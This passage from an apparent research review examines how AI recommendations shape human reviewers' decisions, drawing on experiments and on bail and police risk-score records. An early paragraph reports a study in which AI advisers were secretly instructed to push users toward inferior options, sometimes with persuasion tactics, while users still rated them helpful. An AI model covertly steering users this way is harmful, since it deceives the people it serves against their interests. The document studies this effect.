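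Any single choice between equally qualified candidates is defensible, just as each of the farm analysts' choices was. The harm becomes visible only when someone adds up the choices and sees that one race keeps winning. A reviewer who approves one shortlist at a time may never see that pattern. In some conditions, the AI's bias affected even participants who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking an implicit bias test beforehand helped somewhat, raising the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job by 13%. The online study's participants had no colleagues to answer to. Professional recruiters might resist the AI more, or might follow it faster because they have more résumés to read.

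Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated the options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a friend. One of the four options was designed to be best, but some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior one, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. Those advisers raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser that had only the hidden instruction and 78.9% for one that also used established influence tactics, so an organisation that judged its advisory system by user satisfaction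 would have noticed very little.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Instead of approving or rejecting a claim, a reviewer can often hold off. The benefits officer, for example, can ask for another medical report if the file doesn't settle the claim. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how AI advice affects this kind of restraint. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong.

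The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
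| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments (1a to 3), participants chose whether to ask the AI. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a recommendation does on a reviewer's screen, and the effect was about the same.

People with access to AI answered more questions and got fewer right. In experiment 2, without money at stake, they were correct 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without AI. Their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6. When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more right, though still fewer than people who had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining to answer, but found no sign that it did. This simple kind of accountability therefore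 helps somewhat but leaves most of the effect of AI access in place.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result. But the participants didn't know the tool was unreliable. With 10 cents to win for a right answer or lose for a wrong one, answering has a positive expected value whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant that as a probability, they were right to answer, and their mistake was to believe the AI. They may have overestimated the evidence without lowering the amount they required before answering.

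The researchers designed the questions as a trap, and newer models often answered them correctly, except for the hardest one. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often AI advice misleads people in practice, but they do show what happens when it does. Without a recommendation, someone who doesn't know the answer has some chance of noticing that they don't. A plausible answer on the screen removes that chance, and the officer decides a case they should have sent for another medical report.

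### Experts who change a right answer

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that pathology experts sometimes dropped their own assessments in favour of an AI's. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), they changed a correct tumour-cell estimate to a wrong one. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

The 7% understates how often experts abandoned a right answer when the AI was wrong, because only some of the 560 cases began with the expert right and the AI wrong. But some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The experts always did the unaided round first, and a person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers even without help. The experts' overall performance improved with the AI.

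Because the answers were percentages, Rosbach and colleagues could also look at partial deference. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure. An override log would miss most of this influence, because a pathologist who moves halfway towards a wrong estimate has neither accepted nor rejected it.

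Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, accepting that they would finish less.

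In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. All three samples are small, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also come from the tasks. Experts can find the error in an invalid solution or a bad cell count, but a defensible choice of method contains no error, so their skill at finding errors gives them little protection from the agent's influence.

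### Adding reasons to a recommendation

If a bare recommendation invites deference, the system could also give its reasons so that the reviewer can judge them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, where 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations submitted to a competition for social ventures. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

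Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than evaluators without it. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Evaluators who also saw written reasons agreed with the AI even more often. Measured against in-depth expert assessments, both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, but seeing the reasons brought no further improvement. The group that saw reasons may also have rejected more of the high-potential entries.

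The maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance, seem to conflict with this, but their explanations were easier to check. A highlighted route through a maze lets a person see at once whether the AI is wrong, while a paragraph on why a health start-up lacks promise gives a hurried evaluator nothing comparable to check. The paragraph argues for one side, much as the agent did for the farm analysts, and gives anyone who agrees a ready-made justification.

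The effect is strongest for rejections, where mistakes are harder to catch. An entry that wrongly passes the first screen will face more scrutiny later, but one that is wrongly rejected usually gets no further review, so nobody learns how it would have done. The benefits office has the same problem. Its claimants need refusals to be checked, but once a reviewer accepts a drafted refusal with a fluent rationale, nobody may look at the claim again.

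### Reviewers who reject good advice

People also ignore AI when they should listen. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent. The fact-checkers in the previous section's experiment gave a well-calibrated AI too little weight. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm forecast were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Court and agency records show that judges and caseworkers overrule algorithms too.

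These findings are compatible with the ones on deference, because the same person can follow an AI too readily on a question where they have no view and resist it on one where they trust their own knowledge. Much seems to depend on what the reviewer already thinks or knows about the case. Most of the farm analysts had not taken a side when the agent spoke, and few people could answer the film questions. People who make an estimate first have a position to defend, which is part of the case for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's advice.

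In a grading experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, experts also corrected identical advice differently when it was labeled "AI". Such a label can make an expert more or less willing to intervene in general, but it can't help them pick out the grades that need correcting, because it has no information about whether a particular grade is right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which are what reviewers do, while results for tasks that involve creating something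 pointed towards gains. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments predate current models, which outperform people on many more tasks, so more organisations are probably now in the second situation.

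A reviewer may catch errors even when the human-AI pair is less accurate than the AI alone. In the earlier example, the reviewer checked 400 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and caught 12 of the errors but also rejected 40 correct outputs. The AI alone would have made 20 mistakes, while the pair made 48 (8 missed errors and 40 false rejections). By the standard Vaccaro and colleagues use, the reviewer made things worse. A reviewer who approved everything would have matched the AI's accuracy but caught no errors. The office may still want the first reviewer if each of the 12 errors would have cost a disabled person their income and each false rejection takes the office an extra hour.

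## Does it help to withhold the recommendation or make the reviewer judge first?

In the farm and film experiments, people usually saw the AI's answer before they had their own to compare it with. Evidence-only designs try to prevent this by leaving out the recommendation, while judge-first procedures delay it until the reviewer has made a judgment.

### Bluster and Prudence

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for evidence-only designs by describing two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and lists the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest, but hardly ever gives an opinion. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, yet most AI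 advisers also give a recommendation and then explain it.

Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The software narrows the options to a plausible few, the reviewer picks one to examine, and the software lists the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a doctor has to assign a skin lesion to one of seven conditions, and the software highlights three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against. The doctor can then call up the same kind of list for melanoma.

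The argument has two parts, one about control and the other about how experts think. The usual AI explanation gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so a doctor who leans towards a different diagnosis gets no help in testing it. Research on expert decision-making suggests that experts use intuition to reach a few candidate answers and then look for evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

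Miller proposes this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may still be best for decisions made in bulk, in which case this approach would not suit the benefits officer who has 100 cited claims to get through in a day. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort.

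Some early support for withholding the recommendation came from *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked online participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each underlying fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up before, during and after the AI's help. Participants who saw a recommendation with an explanation chose better while they had help but learned no more than they did without AI. The same was true when they answered before seeing the AI's answer. When they saw only the explanation, they chose better and also learned. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible improvement, their later answers improved by 0.34, compared with 0.14 without AI or an explanation. A second sample gave the same result.

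The likely reason is that "avocados are a significant source of fat" doesn't answer the question, so a person still has to work out which meal it favours. But the simulated AI was always right in these experiments, so they can't show whether people who think harder about an explanation also catch more errors.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a related result among medical students in China. One AI asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, while another answered on request. A week after the tools were withdrawn, 24.6% of the first group diagnosed a difficult case correctly, compared with 14.4% of the second and 9% of students who had worked without AI. The comparison is based on a single case, and the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students.

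### Evidence for every option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested an evidence-only design. They asked 302 people online whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw an AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. The AI was wrong about six of the houses.

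| What participants saw | Disagreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Approximate d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction with its evidence | 26% | 18% | 0.3 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 46% | 41% | 0.1 |
| Evidence for and against every price | 47% | 24% | 0.6 |

The two percentage columns correspond to a catch rate and a false rejection rate, although someone who disagreed with a wrong prediction could still choose another wrong price. The d′ values measure how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. They are rough estimates calculated from these group averages.

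People who saw the evidence for the AI's prediction but not the prediction itself disagreed with the AI far more often, but almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Many found the evidence hard to interpret and relied on what they already believed about houses. People who could compare the evidence for all three prices were better at telling good predictions from bad ones. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

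If the same rates held where errors are rare, such as 20 errors in 400 outputs, reviewers who saw the evidence for every option would catch about 9 errors instead of 5, but would also reject about 93 correct outputs instead of 68.

Withholding the recommendation worked less well for professionals under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated trauma cases and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. The clinicians made correct decisions more often with an AI summary and a recommendation than with no AI, even though the recommendations were occasionally wrong. The summary alone brought no detectable improvement.

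That doesn't prove the recommendation made the difference, because the two AI formats did not differ significantly. The recommendation also appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already decided, so for them it worked much like a judge-first procedure. Some clinicians liked having a check on their decision, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

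### Equal accuracy, different thresholds

Miller and Michaela Benk looked for a subtler effect in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They imagine two forensic analysts who correctly identify the same suspect, one by agreeing with an AI's match and the other by exploring the evidence without a recommendation. If the recommendation has led the first analyst to accept weaker evidence, that analyst will make different mistakes in later cases.

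To test this, they gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants had to decide whether a particular theme was present among 16 words, some of them misleading. The AI's outputs, generated in advance with GPT-4, were right 70% of the time. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI, and the other four each saw a different design.

| Design | Change in evidence threshold compared with no AI |
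| --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence only | −0.09 (p = .137, not significant) |

The threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before saying the theme is present, whatever the AI recommends. All three designs with a recommendation lowered it, and the one that added an explanation lowered it most. The five groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in their ability to tell puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it.

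For a person with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.16, which was the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes the person reports from about 34% to 47%, and the share of false themes from about 3% to 6%. That increase in false themes would mean twice as many false matches in a forensic laboratory. The lower threshold might be an improvement in a word puzzle, because a threshold of 1.16 is well above the neutral value of 0 and leads people to miss most of the real themes.

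The threshold also fell between the practice puzzles and the later ones for people who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation. There was no detectable fall for people who saw only evidence or had no AI. This fits Benk and Miller's view that people gradually adapt their standards to the recommendations they receive.

It is less certain that evidence-only designs avoid the shift. Their change of −0.09 relative to no AI is not significant, and it is compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about 0.21, which is as large as the fall for the bare recommendation. The gap between those two designs is 0.10, and with standard errors of about 0.06 and groups of similar size, a gap that big would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap of 0.25 between evidence only and a recommendation with an explanation is much less likely to arise by chance. The experiment therefore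 supports avoiding persuasive explanations more firmly than avoiding recommendations.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task did better but were no less prone to the shift. However, these were lay people who were good at word puzzles. A pathologist or benefits officer has professional standards of evidence and is accountable for the result, so they might behave differently.

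The evidence-only design was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the recommendation alone. Over 100 cases, that is about 33 extra minutes. The extra time would give an office a steadier threshold but, on this evidence, not more correct decisions.

### Answering before the AI does

A judge-first procedure needs less redesign, because the office can keep its recommendation system and change only when the recommendation appears. Miller thinks this isn't enough, because the system still gives the reviewer no help with any option other than the one it recommends.

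*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with ordinary AI suggestions that came with explanations. In one, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to see it. The 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a substitute. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

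When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with cognitive forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without, but people who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and these figures combine them, so they don't show the effect of judging first alone.

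People who judge first may reject more wrong advice only because they reject more advice in general. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that judging first makes people reflect on what they already know and stick to it, instead of combining it with the AI's advice. That would explain why their participants learned nothing when they judged first. Mastrianni and colleagues note that cognitive forcing can reduce acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations, and Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first used the AI less, even when it was more accurate than they were. In signal detection terms, judging first may change reviewers' threshold for rejecting an output without improving their ability to spot a bad one.

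*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in 373 participants' psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Forcing was particularly ineffective for participants with a low "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition. Requiring every reviewer to judge first may therefore be least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they most need the help.

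A study published in November 2026 is a harder test because the AI became less reliable while physicians were using it. Schlicker and colleagues gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Without prompting, just six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. A direct question raised that share from 12.5% to 37.5%.

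Some of the physicians recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's. This did not improve their performance overall. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every case, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If judging first works as a safeguard, it should have helped in that block, because physicians could only be right by rejecting the AI's output.

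Judging first may have failed to help for several reasons. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the last block, so the physicians' first impressions may have been poor. Whenever a first impression was right, the AI contradicted it. The difference of 13 percentage points may also be partly due to chance, because the two groups were drawn from only 48 people. More than a third of them were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does count against treating the procedure as a reliable defence.

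According to Bihorac, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft ran another trial, in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI. The physicians' reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from that trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's possible diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen the physician's list. When it had not, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases. A physician who judges first and then types that judgment into the AI may get the same ideas back and mistake them for an independent second opinion. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's.

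Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when they saw the recommendation first. In an emergency, making reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation could delay the decision by seconds without improving it.

### A case for each side

An AI could argue for every option instead of withholding its opinion. An agent that had argued equally hard for both measures of productivity might have left more of the choice to the farm analysts.

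In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this with 192 people who answered hard two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it. Half then read an AI's arguments for both answers. Next, everyone chatted with an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and could revise their answer. The AI was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly.

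People who had read both arguments finished with 73% of their answers correct, compared with 69% for the others. The improvement from their first answers did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither group beat the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but they cite a similar pattern in research that used weak AI models as judges. Seeing both sides also made those AI judges less accurate when the AI they were judging was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy, although the people who had read both arguments gave less well-calibrated probabilities.

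That last result points to a problem with arguing both sides. If the AI is right three times out of four, a reviewer should usually lean towards its answer, but can't tell which answer is the AI's when both arguments are equally polished. The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 arguments against its answer support a wrong one. A two-sided format is better suited to questions where both options are defensible, or where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good output.

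In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers estimated the chance that each answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and its reasoning. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list for a Lojban translation, for example, included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of the word the AI had translated as "cry".

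The list of suggested questions didn't help. People who received it got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who researched the answers without AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others were among the worst performers.

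Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. An answer from GPT-4 contained several claims, and finding support for any one of them may have made the whole answer seem more reliable. Confidence rose even among the freelancers who earned an extra $15 for most correct answers.

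All of these people had judged first, which suggests that recording an answer may not protect it. But most knew almost nothing about the subjects. In the first study, their initial answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Recording a guess doesn't make it a judgment, so a judge-first procedure should help more when the reviewer could have decided the case alone.

### Who chooses the evidence

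Evidence-only designs remove the recommendation from the screen, but not the AI's judgment from the decision. The house-price experiment shows how closely the two can be connected. Le and colleagues measured how strongly each fact about a house supported each price, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this price) ÷ P(fact | any other price)]

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 15% of the others. Newness is then four times as common among high-priced houses, so it has a weight of log 4 in favour of "high". A fact that is less common among high-priced houses than among the others has a negative weight. The AI adds up the weights for each price and predicts the one with the largest total, which is enough here because the three prices were equally common in this data.

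A participant who adds up the evidence on the screen will arrive at the prediction that the design was meant to hide. One of the 12 houses had a high price, but the AI predicted "medium", and its evidence was entirely in favour of "medium" and strongly against "high". Every participant chose "medium". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, although no one intended to deceive the participants.

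People can resist the AI's influence if they have a reason to discount an item. Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician who knows that dense hair on a skin image is irrelevant and ignores the weight that the AI attaches to it. This requires the clinician to see the item and to have information that the AI lacks. Participants saw only six of the 28 facts about each house in the data set, chosen with the help of another program, so they couldn't weigh the other 22.

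The same is true of Miller's skin-lesion tool. A doctor can explore any of the seven conditions, but the software highlights three, and a busy doctor has little reason to open the rest. The order of the evidence may also matter, because people give more weight to what they learn first, which is called the anchoring effect. A benefits officer who reads the letter about walking 200 metres before the letter about the fall may reach a different view from one who reads them in the reverse order.

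Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that designers need to help people question an AI's summary of the information as well as its recommendations. Summaries are harder to question because an officer can see a recommendation to refuse and disagree with it, but can't object to the omission of a letter they don't know about.

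## What do records from courts, agencies and firms show?

The experiments so far mostly used simulated cases, in which mistakes had little consequence for the participants. Officials who use advisory systems at work decide who goes to jail or gets police protection, and they may have to defend those decisions in public. Records of these decisions are harder to interpret, though, because often nobody knows which of the system's outputs were wrong.

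### One bail score in two states

After an arrest in the US, a judge often decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return to court or must first deposit money, known as cash bail. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

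Researchers tested the PSA in randomised trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four counties in Utah. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the testing in Dane County, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing in Utah. Judges saw the recommendation in only some cases, but the researchers knew what it was in all of them, so they could measure how often judges disagreed with a recommendation they had never seen, which an ordinary override log can't show.

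Rejecting the advice took little effort. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the Dane County judge could accept, modify or ignore the advice. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. Utah's judges decided from the files without a hearing and entered their decisions online.

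The percentages in the table come from the case counts and shares in the two trials.

| | Dane County | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge disagreed with a recommendation they had not seen | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Judge disagreed with a recommendation they had seen | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Judge set cash bail after seeing advice to release | 11% | 72% |
| Judge released after seeing advice not to | 48% | 16% |

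Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement with it by about 6 percentage points in both Utah and Dane County, so the Utah judges' override rate, which was about twice as high, doesn't show that they were more independent. They rejected more advice because they were much harsher than the formula to begin with, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient than the formula.

It is difficult to work out whether the rejections were right, because if a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by comparing the two randomised groups. They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then reoffends or misses court, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither. The second kind is invisible, but its frequency is

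unnecessary bail = (everyone who would behave if released) − (those released who did behave)

Nobody knows the first quantity on the right, but the coin flip in effect makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

The recommendations changed the judge's decision in about 6 of every 100 cases, but by this measure they did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every PSA recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made about missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. Since the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations only when the judge rejected them, those rejections must have prevented more errors than they caused on these two measures.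 The result assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad.

Utah's raw figures are less informative. When judges saw a PSA recommendation to release a defendant, 11.8% of those they released had a new arrest or citation, compared with 14.8% of those given cash bail. The judges may have identified some of the riskier defendants. But bail also affects the figures, because defendants held in jail can't commit new crimes outside it.

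Imai and colleagues argue that even a perfect prediction of what people would do if released wouldn't be enough to decide who should get bail. They divide defendants into four types: those who wouldn't reoffend with or without bail, those who would reoffend either way, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, and those whom it would cause to reoffend. The PSA is meant to predict only what happens without bail, so it can't separate people whom bail would stop from people who would reoffend regardless. A judge could therefore be right to reject a recommendation based on an accurate risk score.

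### A 95% acceptance rate in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a detailed form about the circumstances and severity of the crime. According to *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021), the software returns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". The officer chooses protective measures to match that level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that these range from an occasional discreet check on the woman to an alarm button.

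Officers can raise VioGén's risk rating by hand, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged 95% of the time. Officials gave roughly the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and hand their decision over to the system. It also cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work, and notes that it is unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman receives.

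The 95% figure can't show that officers defer too much, because Spain has no comparison group like the one in the American trials. Such a group would consist of officers who rate cases without seeing the software's level. If they disagreed with the software in 6% of cases, an override rate of 5% would mean that seeing the level had hardly any influence, whereas if they disagreed in 30%, it would mean the influence was large. The software also calculates the level from officers' own answers, so some of the agreement may reflect judgments they had already made while filling in the form.

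The outcomes are alarming, but they don't settle whether human reviewers have meaningful control either. The Star reports that since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

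These figures show that low ratings can be fatally wrong. To judge whether the officers should have caught the errors, we would also need to know what evidence they had at the time. If a woman described a threat that the form had no place for, the human check failed. If the officer had no sign that the danger was greater than the software estimated, the only way to catch the error would have been to raise the ratings of many women with similar files, leaving less police protection for others.

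Independent evidence is scarce. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas relied on limited data, and that critics object that researchers who work on VioGén carried out its more favourable evaluations. A low override rate is a good reason to investigate such a system, but it can occur whether people review the output carefully or hardly at all.

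### Advice without new information

A recommendation might influence officials by giving them new information about the case, or simply by endorsing one of their options. Kentucky provides an unusual chance to separate these effects. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a version in which court staff added up points for factors such as earlier missed court dates. Staff then phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided within a few minutes.

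In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It did not change how the risk score was calculated. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

About 90% of cases fell into the two lower risk groups, but before the change judges released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation, before and after the change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law advised against it.

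The recommendation caused only part of that increase. The law also required staff to tell judges the risk level. This had been optional, so some judges were hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by an estimated 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. That increase is relative to a low base. In the simpler comparison at that boundary, release rose by 6.2 percentage points, from 16%.

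A second check covered only people with minor charges and no risk factors. They were so obviously low-risk that judges could hardly learn anything new from a formal label, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a release that went wrong. In a simplified version of the model, a judge releases someone without money bail if

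chance of misconduct × blame for the release < chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If misconduct after release brings the judge 5 units of blame and a detention brings 1, the expected blame is 0.75 for release and 0.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame, reducing it to 3 units for misconduct after release, the expected blame for release falls to 0.45 and the judge releases the defendant without having learned anything new about them.

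The data fit this account but don't prove it. The duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation, so Albright's estimate includes any effect of the small extra effort of giving one. Some judges may also have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made its wishes clear, rather than because they wanted protection from blame.

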